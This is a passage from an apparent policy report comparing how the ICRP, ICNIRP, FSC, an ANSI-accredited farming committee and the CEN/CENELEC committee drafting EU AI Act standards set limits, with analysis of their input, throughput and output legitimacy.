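2. Extend the estimate to low doses. There is little direct evidence of harm at yearly doses near the limit, so the ICRP assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is completely safe. This is the linear no-threshold model. The ICRP also halves the risk per sievert found at high doses, on the view that radiation does less damage when the dose is small or spread over time.
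3. Combine different harms. For adult workers, the ICRP put the risk in 1990 at 4.0% per sievert for fatal cancer, 0.8% for non-fatal cancer and 0.8% for severe hereditary effects, a total of 5.6%. Publication 103 reduced the total to 4.2%, of which cancer accounts for 4.1% and hereditary effects for 0.1%.
4. Decide how much lifetime risk a worker can be asked to bear. The ICRP settled on the risk from a total dose of about 1 Sv.
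5. Convert that total into a rule. Spread over a working life of 47 years, 1 Sv is about 20 mSv a year. The limit is an average of 20 mSv a year over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any one year.

The risk from one year at the limit, using the 2007 figure, is:

0.020 Sv × 0.042 per Sv = 0.00084

On the 2007 figure, a worker who receives 20 mSv in a year incurs a risk of about 8 in 10,000. This covers fatal and non-fatal cancers, which usually appear decades after the exposure, and hereditary disorders, weighted for severity. On the 1990 figures, the risk is 8 in 10,000 for fatal cancer alone and about 11 in 10,000 for all the harms together. A worker who received 20 mSv every year for 47 years would accumulate 0.94 Sv and, on the 2007 figure, a risk of about 4%.

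The ICRP worked out the consequences of four yearly doses for someone who received them throughout a career, rather than starting from a tolerable yearly risk and working backwards. In 1977 it had done something closer to the latter, when it compared radiation work with accidental deaths in safe industries. By 1990 it had given up the comparison, partly because safety standards differ between countries and because it saw little reason to think society expects the same safety in every industry.

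| Consequence | 10 mSv a year | 20 mSv a year | 30 mSv a year | 50 mSv a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate total dose | 0.5 Sv | 1.0 Sv | 1.4 Sv | 2.4 Sv |
| Chance of a fatal cancer caused by the work | 1.8% | 3.6% | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| The same, plus weighted non-fatal cancers and hereditary effects | 2.5% | 5% | 7.5% | 12% |
| Average loss of life expectancy at age 18 | 0.2 years | 0.5 years | 0.7 years | 1.1 years |

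The ICRP judged that its previous limit of 50 mSv a year was probably too high. It said a risk of death above 8% would be widely seen as excessive, especially in occupations that were mostly new and ought to set an example. It then chose a limit of 1 Sv over a working life, without explaining why 30 mSv a year was also too high or why 10 mSv a year would have been needlessly strict.

The limit for the public, 1 mSv a year, has a different basis. The ICRP found that the estimated consequences of doses between 1 and 5 mSv gave "no easy basis for a judgement", so it also looked at natural radiation. People who live at high altitude or on certain kinds of rock receive at least 1 mSv a year more than others, and the ICRP thought this difference could hardly be called unacceptable. The argument is weaker than it looks, because people may put up with a natural risk and still object when a company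 imposes an equal one. The ICRP itself relies on that distinction when explaining why its limits cover only exposures that someone has chosen to create.

### Findings and value choices

The cancer counts are findings, but the assumption that risk falls in a straight line with dose, even at low doses, is partly a scientific inference and partly a precaution, because the evidence near the limit is too weak to settle the question. Weinberg called questions of this kind trans-scientific.

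The ICRP makes a value choice when it combines the harms. It weights a non-fatal cancer by how often that type kills, so a non-fatal skin cancer counts as about a hundredth of a death and a non-fatal leukaemia as almost a whole death. Someone who cared more about years of illness, or about disfigurement, would weight them differently. The choice of 1 Sv, like the choice of any tolerable-risk level, is entirely a value judgement.

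The ICRP is candid about much of this. Publication 60 calls the method "inevitably subjective", says that it includes social judgements, and accepts that other people may reach their own conclusions. The public's limits for the eyes and skin are ten times stricter than the workers' limits, and Publication 60 describes that factor as "arbitrary". A trade union arguing for 10 mSv could take the figures it needed from the ICRP's table.

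This openness has two weaknesses. The ICRP's case against 50 mSv depends on what people would think of the risk, but the passage making it cites no survey of workers or anyone else. The ICRP also accepts that the limit depends on values and that different societies might judge the risk differently, yet it advises all countries to use the same dose limit and to express their differences through stricter targets for particular sources of radiation.

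Radiation protection partly separates the science from the choice of limits. The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, whose member states appoint its scientists, reviews the evidence on harm. The ICRP draws on those reviews when it recommends limits, though it also has its own committee on radiation effects. Unlike in Norway's system for chemicals, the choice of a limit is not treated as political, and a second group of specialists recommends the tolerable risk. Governments can reject the recommendation, but most have adopted it.

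### Why accidents do not fit the method

The worker limit covers doses that people receive and employers can measure. Accident risk is harder to limit because, as the ICRP pointed out in Publication 60, nobody can determine the probability of an accident by observation, and estimates have to come from models of how a plant might fail. The ICRP did not yet recommend a yearly limit on an individual's risk from accidents.

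The ICRP also warned against judging accidents by the expected number of deaths, because that figure obscures the fact that either nothing happens or the full disaster does. By that measure, a frequent small accident and a rare large one also count as equally bad whenever the expected deaths are the same. The same objection applies to the AI risk line described earlier. An AI body could copy the ICRP's practice of publishing what each possible limit would mean for the people exposed, but not the derivation, which starts from cancers that researchers have already counted.

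### A narrow circle of experts

The ICRP's members choose their own successors, so critics can fairly ask why they should decide how much risk a hospital technician must tolerate. The ICRP answers that its members serve as independent experts and that anyone may comment on its drafts. These safeguards help correct factual errors, which outsiders can report, but they help less with deciding how much risk is tolerable, because members may keep choosing people who share their outlook.

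The ICRP's independence from the nuclear industry and the medical profession is another concern. It takes money from industry, and in September 2025 it held a workshop in partnership with the World Nuclear Association, the industry's international body. Its rule on donors bars them from buying a seat or the choice of a topic, but an organisation that depends mainly on donations still has some reason to avoid offending its donors. The constitution requires Main Commission members to leave any discussion in which a personal interest might conflict with their duty to the charity.

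The record does not suggest that the nuclear industry has simply captured the ICRP. In November 2026 the World Nuclear Association called on the ICRP and governments to take a simpler approach to very low doses. *New approach to very low radiation doses needed, says nuclear industry* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports the Association's complaint of a "double standard", under which regulators control planned man-made exposures however small but ignore doses from food or flying. An industry that had captured the ICRP would have less to complain about, although lobbyists often ask for more than they have.

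Medicine is a similar case. The ICRP sets no dose limits for patients, which suits radiologists, but it has a good reason, since patients usually benefit from the exposure and a limit could prevent life-saving treatment. Publication 60 also criticised the profession, noting that doses from similar X-ray examinations could differ by a factor of 100 and that hospitals had cheap ways to reduce them.

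### The dispute over the straight line

Some critics think that low doses are harmless or even beneficial, in which case rules based on the linear model make companies spend money without reducing harm. Others accept the model but object to how much risk regulators allow. The UK government's advice on Publication 103 records the ICRP's position that the linear model is appropriate "for radiological protection purposes" below 100 mSv. Saying that the model is a sensible basis for rules is easier to defend than claiming to know what happens at 5 mSv.

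A rough calculation shows why the dispute has lasted. Suppose 10,000 workers each receive 20 mSv once, and about 2,000 of them would die of cancer anyway. At 4% per sievert, the model predicts eight extra deaths. Chance alone would commonly move the total by about 40 in either direction, so researchers could not detect the eight extra deaths. Even if they knew the normal cancer death rate exactly, they would need about a million such workers before the predicted excess was twice as large as the typical chance variation.

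Larger doses accumulated over many years are easier to study, but those studies don't settle the effects of the lowest doses, so the choice of assumption depends partly on which mistake is worse. Limits based on the linear model waste money if there is a threshold below which radiation does no harm, while limits that assume a threshold will allow deaths that nobody can trace to radiation if there isn't one.

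### ICNIRP and radio waves

The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP) is a separate private body that recommends limits for radio waves, including those from mobile phones. Its *Commission* page describes a chair, a vice-chair and up to 12 other members, all independent experts whose declarations of personal interests are public.

ICNIRP treats harmful heating of the body as the established danger from radio waves. For whole-body exposure, it takes the level at which such heating might begin and divides it by ten for workers and by 50 for the public. The ICRP assumes that some risk remains below its limit and has to say how much is tolerable, whereas ICNIRP holds that its limits prevent the established harm. ICNIRP's opponents therefore argue mainly about whether it has overlooked other harms and chosen members who would overlook them.

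In 2020 Michèle Rivasi and Klaus Buchner, two members of the European Parliament, published a report accusing ICNIRP of being a closed circle with ties to the telecommunications industry. They said it left out scientists who suspected harm at lower exposures. ICNIRP maintains that it takes no money from industry and that its members may not work for industry. These rules do not address the charge that its members think alike. But leaving scientists out does not show that they were right about the harm, and a committee that included every dissenting view would not necessarily judge the evidence better.

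### The American challenge

The ICRP is now revising its whole system. Its working groups are reconsidering the evidence on low doses, how the system adds up different harms, and the meaning of "reasonableness" and "tolerability". The United States has also questioned two of the system's foundations.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider the linear model and the principle that doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). ALARA requires an operator to reduce its workers' doses even when they are already below the limit, if it can do so at a reasonable cost. In *Linear No-Threshold Model and Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (2021), the NRC had rejected three petitions against the linear model.

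The NRC published its proposed rule on 15 July 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) considers it potentially the most significant revision of American radiation standards since 1991. The order had said that the linear model lacked a sound scientific basis, but the NRC proposed to keep it, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The NRC would also keep the dose limits, but would replace ALARA with specific protective measures that become stricter as doses approach the limit. McDermott's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying, "We're just removing the ambiguity." The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA. The NRC's change was still a proposal in mid-November 2026, according to the campaign group that published *Reframing radiation exposure as a “benefit”*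 (Beyond Nuclear International, 2026).

Nieh has a point about ambiguity, since operators and inspectors can disagree about what is reasonable. But keeping the limits does not preserve the level of protection. The ICRP described its worker limit as the point at which regular exposure is only just tolerable, and it expected ALARA to hold nearly everyone well below it. The American limit is 50 mSv a year, a level the ICRP rejected in 1990. If doses rose towards that limit, a few workers could face risks close to those in the last column of the table. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) objects that the NRC confirmed the science but weakened the protection anyway.

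The order presented the dispute as scientific, but the NRC kept the scientific assumption and proposed to change a value choice, namely how much effort operators should make to reduce a risk already within the limit. An elected government has a better claim to make that choice than the ICRP does. It would make the choice more honestly if it told workers how much extra risk it was prepared to accept on their behalf.

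### How the ICRP meets the three criteria

The ICRP does badly on input legitimacy. Radiation workers and people who live near nuclear plants have no vote on its recommendations and do not choose the people who do. Governments add some democratic approval when they adopt the limits, and the American proposal shows that they can also refuse the ICRP's advice.

The ICRP has better throughput legitimacy than ACGIH because it publishes the risk it considers tolerable, gives most of its reasons and consults on its drafts. However, it is not accountable to any outside body for the limits it chooses.

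The ICRP is strongest on output legitimacy. Most countries have adopted its limits, and national inspectors can enforce them because workers wear badges that record their doses. Publication 60 credits the emphasis on keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA) with substantial reductions in workers' doses. Nobody can count the cancers that the limits have prevented, but regulators can tell from the dose records whether exposure is falling.

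## Sustainability standards written by balanced stakeholder committees

The IASB, ACGIH and ICRP leave their decisions to small groups of specialists. Many sustainability standards instead come from multi-stakeholder bodies, where companies and campaigners decide together. These bodies offer a test of whether wide participation produces rules that people accept and that work.

### A committee of 58

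In 2007 Scientific Certification Systems, an American certification company, wanted to turn its draft standard for sustainable farming into a national standard. It asked the Leonardo Academy, a non-profit in Wisconsin, to run the process. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, had accredited the Academy, so the Academy had to follow ANSI's rules on openness and balance. Under the customary test for balance, no single interest group may hold a majority of the committee, or more than a third if the standard concerns safety (ANSI, 2025).

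*Legitimacy and Standard Development in Multi-stakeholder Initiatives*, by the sociologists Hatanaka and Konefal, gives the fullest account of what followed. The Academy advertised for members, received nearly 200 applications and chose 58 people. It sorted them into producers, users, environmentalists and a general category for everyone else. Each member had one vote, regardless of their organisation's size. Observers could speak and help with drafting, and the Academy put nearly all the minutes online. Scientific Certification Systems also took a seat.

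Objections to the draft began before the committee met. It went further than the rules for organic food, and early in 2008 the American biotechnology industry's trade association complained that it ruled out some technologies from the start. The Academy's president, Michael Arny, replied that the draft was only a placeholder. The US Department of Agriculture then objected that genetically modified (GM) crops and synthetic fertilisers could be part of sustainable farming, and in September it asked ANSI to withdraw the Academy's accreditation. ANSI refused, but warned the Academy to make sure that all stakeholders were adequately represented.

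At its first meeting, also in September 2008, the committee set the draft aside with only two objections. But members disagreed about the committee's composition. A horticulture specialist complained that livestock farming had no representatives. An environmentalist replied that fewer than one in four members were environmentalists, that producers probably already held more than half the seats, and that he was wary of adding more.

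### The vote in Arkansas

The conflict peaked at a meeting in Arkansas in June 2010. The main formal question was whether the standard should have several levels or a single pass mark, but the underlying dispute was whether a farm growing GM crops could count as sustainable at all. Supporters of organic and other alternative farming, who called themselves the Earthworms, coordinated their votes over a mailing list and on their laptops during the meeting. The conventional side organised as well. Motions needed only a simple majority, and the committee narrowly approved principles closer to the Earthworms' position.

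In October 2010 ten members resigned (eleven by the Academy's count), including representatives of the American Farm Bureau, the National Corn Growers Association and the American Soybean Association. Another 46 farming organisations endorsed their letter. A press release from one of them, the biotechnology association BIO (2010), quotes the letter's main complaint, that conventional agriculture accounted for 95% of American production but had "a decidedly minor voice" on the committee. In Leonardo Academy's *National Sustainable Agriculture Standard Development Update* (2010), Arny answered that the four categories provided the necessary balance. Three more members left in February 2011.

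Both sides had a reasonable argument, because ANSI's test considers members' roles, not their opinions. An organic grower and a maize growers' association are both producers, but they would vote against each other on GM crops. A committee can therefore pass the test and still lean heavily to one side on the question that divides it most. Allocating seats by share of production would not have been neutral either, because conventional farmers would then have controlled a standard that many supporters hoped would change conventional farming.

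### Why more participation did not mean more legitimacy

Hatanaka and Konefal interviewed 17 people in 2011 and 2012: 11 sitting members, three former members, two observers and one facilitator at the Academy. They also attended meetings from 2011 and analysed minutes, letters and press coverage. They judged the process by input, procedural and output legitimacy. Their procedural legitimacy is close to what Schmidt calls throughput, but by output legitimacy they meant support for the standard and its adoption, which Mena and Palazzo would call coverage.

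Hatanaka and Konefal found that input, output and throughput legitimacy can move in different directions, although researchers often assume they rise together. The Academy recruited so broadly that its committee was too divided to reach consensus, and the meetings became a contest between two organised camps. The losing camp then walked out, taking with it the people best placed to persuade ordinary farmers to use the standard. The remaining committee represented American farming less well but worked together more smoothly.

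One case can show that the three can diverge, but not how often they do. The account of the walkout also relies on memory, because the researchers began observing after the first ten had left, and it comes mostly from people who stayed. Many of them thought the resignations were meant to discredit the project. A former member said the Earthworms had pretended to join a consensus and changed their position at the last moment. Several people on the alternative side admitted they would probably have resigned too if they had lost.

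The voting rule may be as much to blame as the breadth of the committee. One interviewee described the problem as a vote of 27 to 25, a 52% majority, after which many of the 25 leave. The committee raised its threshold to 60% in 2011, after the resignations, and ANSI's example of consensus requires two-thirds of those voting. A higher threshold in Arkansas would have stopped either camp from imposing its definition, but might have left the committee without one. Scharpf's condition for majority rule, that the winners and losers share a strong sense of common identity, did not hold.

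### What became of the farming standard

The committee had shrunk to 48 members by early 2012 but continued its work. ANSI approved the standard on 3 November 2015, eight years after work began. Leonardo Academy's *ANSI Approves LEO-4000* (2015) describes a standard for crops with four levels, from bronze to platinum. A farm must meet fixed requirements for its level and choose a set number of optional ones, and an outside verifier checks compliance.

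There is little sign that the standard was widely adopted. ANSI (2017) gave certification firms two more months to join a pilot scheme for checking farms, which suggests that few had applied. Under ANSI's rules, approval of a standard expires after ten years unless the developer renews it, so this standard's approval was due to expire in November 2025.

The project started with strong input legitimacy but lost much of it when the conventional growers left. Its throughput legitimacy was mostly good, with public minutes, equal votes and an outside body that heard complaints. One weakness was that the company that wrote the first draft also had a vote and, according to BIO, was the main financial sponsor. Output legitimacy was poor because a standard that few farms use can do little for soil or water, however good its contents.

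### Three chambers of equal weight

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) has kept opposing interests in one organisation for much longer. Environmental groups, timber businesses and community organisations founded it in 1993, a year after governments at the Rio Earth Summit failed to agree on a treaty to protect forests. The FSC writes rules for forest management, and independent auditors inspect forests against them. Timber from forests that pass can carry the FSC label.

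FSC members belong to an economic, a social or an environmental chamber, and each chamber has a third of the total vote however many members it has. Within each chamber, members from richer and poorer countries have half the votes each. Leaving that second division aside, suppose 1,000 members vote on a motion to ban a pesticide:

| Chamber | Members | In favour | Share in favour | Contribution to the weighted vote |
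|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 600 | 120 | 20% | 6.7% |
| Environmental | 300 | 270 | 90% | 30.0% |
| Social | 100 | 85 | 85% | 28.3% |
| All | 1,000 | 475 | 47.5% | 65.0% |

The motion would fail on a simple count of members, but it has 65% of the weighted vote. One social member's vote counts as much as six economic members' votes, so companies gain no voting power by signing up more companies.

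Even with equal weights, two chambers could overrule the third, much as the Earthworms overruled the conventional growers, unless the threshold for passing a motion prevented it. If this motion needed two-thirds of the weighted vote, it would narrowly fail. It would also fail if it needed a majority in every chamber, because only 20% of the economic members support it. Thresholds like these give each interest something close to a veto, which makes a walkout less likely but also makes it harder to pass a rule that burdens any one group.

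### What certification does for forests

It is hard to tell whether the resulting rules protect forests, because managers who already run their forests well are more likely to seek certification. *Multi-stakeholder Initiatives on Sustainability* (de Bakker, Rasche and Ponte, 2019), a review of 293 articles on multi-stakeholder bodies, found that most of the research was qualitative and that it was often unclear whether joining a scheme had caused a company to change. The better studies compare certified forests with similar uncertified ones, preferably over time.

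These standards have had mixed results. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018), in *Does Eco-Certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?*, compared forests in Mexico before and after FSC certification with uncertified ones, and could not detect any effect on deforestation. Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015), in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, matched villages near certified logging concessions in Kalimantan with villages near uncertified ones. Between 2000 and 2008, certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points and respiratory infections by about a third, but it also left more small gaps in the forest and had no clear effect on fires.

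Wildlife seems to do better in certified forests. Zwerts and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 on 474 camera-trap sites in 14 logging concessions, seven of them certified, in Gabon and the Republic of Congo. The cameras recorded more mammals in the certified concessions, and the difference was largest for big animals such as forest elephants and gorillas, plausibly because certified companies do more to control hunting and close old logging roads. However, the companies chose whether to seek certification, so some of the difference may have existed before they were certified.

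Burivalova and colleagues (2017) reviewed studies of certification in tropical forests and concluded that it brought substantial environmental benefits but usually reduced short-term profit. They warned that very few studies met the standards for formal impact evaluation. On this evidence, certification probably improves how companies log a forest, but its effect on whether the forest survives varies from place to place. In Mexico, much of the pressure to clear land comes from farming, which a logging standard can do little about.

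The FSC has the strongest input legitimacy of the private bodies described so far, since groups that speak for forest communities and wildlife vote with the same weight as the companies. Its throughput legitimacy is also good. It publishes its standards, consults the public and uses outside audits, though forest managers choose and pay their own auditors. Its output legitimacy is moderate, but researchers can measure it because satellites and cameras record what happens to trees and animals.

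### Who comments on sustainability standards

Most people affected by a standard will never join a committee or a chamber, but standard-setters usually offer them a public comment period. The best evidence on the effects of these periods comes from *Effects of stakeholder input on voluntary sustainability standards* (van der Ven, 2022), which uses 7,945 comments from eight consultations held by six organisations. The standards covered farmed fish, aluminium, cotton, jewellery, water use and agriculture. Research assistants classified each comment by its author and aim, then checked whether the next version of the standard contained a matching change.

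Companies and their associations wrote 39% of the comments, and two-thirds of those that were not anonymous. Non-governmental organisations wrote 11%. Only 19 comments came from members of the public acting for themselves. Most comments proposed little or no change, with 40% simply agreeing with the text and 23% suggesting that it be clearer.

About 8% of the comments led to a visible change. The success rate depended heavily on what the comment asked for.

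| Aim of the comment | Comments | Followed by a matching change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken the standard | 845 | 240 | 28.4% |
| Clarify it | 1,799 | 256 | 14.2% |
| Strengthen it | 519 | 42 | 8.1% |

Requests to weaken a standard outnumbered requests to strengthen it by less than two to one, but successful requests to weaken outnumbered successful requests to strengthen by almost six to one. Weakening requests had the highest success rate at five of the six organisations, so the pattern does not depend only on the agricultural standard that supplied 86% of the sample.

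NGOs asked for weaker rules about as often as companies did, in just over 9% of their comments, so large companies are not solely to blame. Comments from industry were less likely than others to lead to a change, though this may be because more than half of them only expressed agreement. Small businesses had more success than other groups, and about half of their successful comments asked for a weaker rule. Companies sometimes ask for stricter rules out of self-interest. Van der Ven suspects that one jewellery firm wanted a ban on buying from unregistered small-scale miners in order to raise costs for smaller competitors. More than half of the weakening comments were anonymous, so nobody can say who gained most from the process.

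The study does not show that the comments caused the changes, or that the new standards were laxer overall than the old ones. An organisation may publish an ambitious draft because it expects to retreat from parts of it. The classification also treats a lower pesticide limit and a demand for more pesticide paperwork as the same kind of strengthening.

Even so, the results are evidence against the common belief that open consultation makes a standard stricter. Consultation improves throughput legitimacy by letting outsiders correct mistakes and point out unclear wording. But the people with the most reason to read a long technical draft are usually those who will have to comply with it, and a standard-setter that needs them to sign up has good reason to listen to them.

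### When companies can leave

A company in a voluntary scheme has power through its ability to leave as well as its votes. Conventional farmers lost little by abandoning the Academy's committee, since they could sell their crops without its label. They could also work on standards elsewhere. BIO promised to pursue sustainability "in another venue", and those who resigned in 2011 said other projects would produce useful standards for their industry much faster.

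One alternative was Field to Market, which developed sustainability measures for American crops. In *Multi-stakeholder initiatives and the divergent construction and implementation of sustainable agriculture*, Konefal, Hatanaka and Constance (2017) compared Field to Market with the Academy's standard and a third project, the Stewardship Index for Specialty Crops. They found two competing ideas of sustainability, one concerned with using resources more efficiently and the other with keeping farms and ecosystems resilient. Their earlier study, *Patchworks of Sustainable Agriculture Standards and Metrics in the United States* (2014), concluded that such projects were mostly making small adjustments to industrial farming. *Sustainability assemblages*, by Konefal, Hatanaka and colleagues, describes how Field to Market and the Stewardship Index have since moved on to promoting their measures to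 farmers.

Forestry has had rival schemes almost from the beginning. The American timber industry created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative in the 1990s. The Land Report's *Leading Harvest Sets the Standard* recounts that the industry approached conservation groups to assure the public that it was managing land responsibly. In 1999, European forest owners set up what is now the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification, which covers far more forest than the FSC.

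A rival label limits what the FSC's members can vote for. Suppose the FSC label earns a forest owner $6 a hectare in better sales and costs $5 to comply with, while a laxer label earns $4 and costs $2. The owner makes $1 from the FSC label and $2 from the rival, so the owner switches. To keep that owner, the FSC must either bring the cost of its rules below $4 or persuade buyers to pay more for its label. The economic chamber has a third of the votes, but because its members can leave, they also influence how the other two chambers vote.

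Competition can also make a scheme's governance more balanced. The Sustainable Forestry Initiative later became independent of the trade association that founded it and gave environmental, social and economic interests equal shares of its board. Competition from the FSC gave it more reason to do so. Environmental groups can also leave a scheme. Greenpeace International, which had helped to found the FSC, left in 2018 because it thought the scheme no longer protected forests reliably. The threat of leaving gives such groups some leverage, because the label is worth little to a timber company if campaigners stop vouching for it.

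One of Hatanaka and Konefal's interviewees wondered whether a weak standard on many acres would do more good than a strict one on few. Either could make sense in farming and forestry, because a strict standard protects the land it covers whatever the neighbours do. A strict limit on catastrophic AI risk would do much less good if even one company stayed outside it. Suppose 20 companies each pose a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a disaster, and a strict limit would cut each company's share to 1 in 10,000. If all 20 comply, the combined yearly risk is about 0.2%. If one company loses the vote and leaves, the risk is about 1.2%, and that company accounts for most of it. A balanced committee could give the public a real say in such a limit, but the public would get the protection it voted for only if a law, or customers that no company could afford to lose, kept every company bound by the result.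 Proposals to let AI companies choose among competing licensed regulators face the same problem.

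## European standards for the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets compulsory requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. An AI company therefore has less freedom than a timber company, which can drop a forest label and go on selling timber. The Act states its requirements in general terms, and the European Commission has asked two private associations, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation (CENELEC), to write the technical detail. Their members are national standards bodies.

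### From lifts to fundamental rights

The arrangement is older than AI. Since 1985, EU product laws have normally stated only what a product must achieve and left standards bodies to work out how. The legal scholar Jerome De Cooman (2025), in *La légitimité de la standardisation de l'équité par le Règlement (UE)*, lists about 30 laws of this type, covering products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. A standard written at the Commission's request is called a harmonised standard, and it goes through five steps:

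1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a formal request.
2. Experts appointed by national standards bodies draft the text in working groups.
3. The national bodies open the finished draft to public comment.
4. The national bodies vote on it.
5. The Commission checks the text against the law and the request. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

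CEN and CENELEC set up a committee for AI, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), in June 2021. The Commission sent its first request for standards in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and replaced it with an amended one in 2025.

*European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) gives several reasons why governments delegate such work. Standards bodies have technical knowledge that lawmakers lack, and they can revise a standard faster than a parliament can amend a law. Politicians may also be glad to have someone else settle a sensitive question out of public view, but that convenience does not justify the resulting rule to anyone else.

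According to De Cooman, the AI Act is the first EU law to rely on harmonised standards to protect fundamental rights. Engineers can test whether a lift cable holds ten people, but to decide when a recruitment program treats women fairly, they must first choose among definitions of fairness that favour different people. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) warned before the Act passed that standards bodies seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights.

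### What a company gains by following the standards

Once the Commission has cited a standard, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators assume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may prove compliance in another way, but it must then work out what the law requires and persuade the authorities that its reading is correct. Most companies prefer to follow the standard, so De Cooman agrees with earlier scholars that the standards bodies are the "true" regulators of these products.

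The reward for applying harmonised standards is larger for some AI systems. Providers of most high-risk systems, such as those that score people's creditworthiness, assess their own compliance. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may do so only if they have applied harmonised standards or rules written by the Commission. Otherwise an outside body has to assess the system. The standards that JTC 21 writes can therefore determine whether an independent body assesses a face-recognition product before it goes on sale.

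The standards' legal status is unusual for private documents. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the court found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards even though they are copyrighted, as Fortuna (2024) reported for Euronews.

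The European Commission's 2025 request concerns high-risk systems, which include AI used in recruitment, lending, insurance and critical infrastructure. JTC 21's standards for these systems cover matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, and the committee is not working on catastrophic risk. The Act also allows harmonised standards for the most capable general-purpose models, but the 2025 request did not ask for any, and the Commission described the committee's task in the same terms in February 2026. A separate code of practice covers those models. JTC 21 is still relevant to them because the EU would probably use a similar process if it requested a standard on catastrophic risk.

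### One committee, two majorities

Companies are a majority of JTC 21 by one count and a minority by another. The first count comes from a January 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors business lobbying in Brussels. Of the committee's 143 members, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% (Euronews, 2025). Almost a quarter of these 78 came from American companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. Civil society accounted for 9% of the members.

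The second count comes from the committee, whose task group on inclusiveness sent out a questionnaire in March 2025 about the nationality, gender and interests of the experts in the committee's working groups. The European Commission reports that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half.

Both results could be accurate, because they depend heavily on which category consultants are counted in. The first three rows below follow the campaign group's count, and the last row is the remainder.

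| Group | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Civil society | about 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | about 52 | 36% |

Business has 78 of the 143 members (55%) if consultants count as business, but only 54 (38%) if they count as independents. The Commission does not define "independents", so a self-employed consultant could truthfully choose that label while earning most of their income from AI companies. For this reason, Corporate Europe Observatory wanted consultants to name their clients.

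The difference could also come from who was sampled. Suppose a committee has 200 experts, 110 from business and 90 from elsewhere. If 40% of the business experts answer a questionnaire and 60% of the others do, the replies come from 44 business experts and 54 others, so the others make up 55% of the replies but only 45% of the committee. Such a gap in response rates is plausible when a task group on inclusiveness asks the questions, since people who care about inclusiveness are more likely to reply. The Commission gives no response rate, and the full results are on an online platform that requires a password. The two counts may also cover different people, because one is of committee members and the other is of experts in the committee's working groups.

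Neither count shows that the people most exposed to high-risk AI are well represented. The questionnaire's majority combines civil society with officials and academics, who may know a great deal but do not represent people such as rejected loan applicants. Even if every consultant were independent, civil society would still hold about one place in eleven.

### Who votes, and who can afford to attend

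Counting the experts also gives little indication of who holds power, because the national standards bodies cast the final vote. EU law requires standards bodies to encourage the participation of small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers, but De Cooman points out that it gives these groups no right to vote. They can vote only if the standards bodies' own rules allow it. De Cooman asks whether the law's promises of participation are "pious wishes".

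Four European organisations represent these groups, and all four follow JTC 21's work. The EU helps fund their participation in standard-setting in every field, including AI.

| Organisation | Speaks for | Average EU grant per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small companies | €1.65 million | Leads the working group that drafts the risk and quality management standards |
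| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the inclusiveness task group |

These roles matter because whoever leads a working group can influence which problems it discusses and when it closes an argument. But the organisation with the most important post, and the largest grant, represents companies. Small firms have different interests from Microsoft, but they too would have to comply with the standards. In van der Ven's study of sustainability consultations, small businesses often succeeded when they asked for weaker rules.

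Other participants include the children's rights charity 5Rights and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that several non-profit organisations attended the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, alongside ANEC, ETUC and Small Business Standards. About 200 people from 22 European countries had registered.

Attending takes a lot of money and time. *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance*, a conference paper on standards bodies, calls the cost of participation "often prohibitively high". The Commission's 2025 evaluation of the system found that EU funding offset most of the four organisations' costs, but they still struggled with how long the work takes, how the standards bodies govern themselves and how few people understand standardisation.

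Mélanie Gornet (2025) interviewed experts from JTC 21 about their work for *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis at Télécom Paris. Experts from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and people from civil society were often frustrated because they lacked the time or money to do the job properly. A company with four experts can send one to each of four meetings held on the same day and compare notes afterwards, but a lone academic has to choose one. If this is right, a committee could have as many members from academia and civil society as from business and still produce texts written mostly by business.

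JTC 21's input legitimacy is fairly weak, though stronger than ACGIH's. An elected parliament and national governments wrote the requirements that the standards are supposed to serve, and groups representing workers and consumers are present throughout. But these groups have no vote, so their presence counts mainly as throughput legitimacy, and individuals harmed by a high-risk system cannot directly choose or remove the people who write the standards.

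### The case for industry expertise

The Commission defends the companies' large role on the grounds that turning a legal requirement into a technical specification takes specialists, many of whom work in industry. It adds that it is reasonable for companies to take an active part because they are the main users of harmonised standards, which they follow to be sure of meeting the law.

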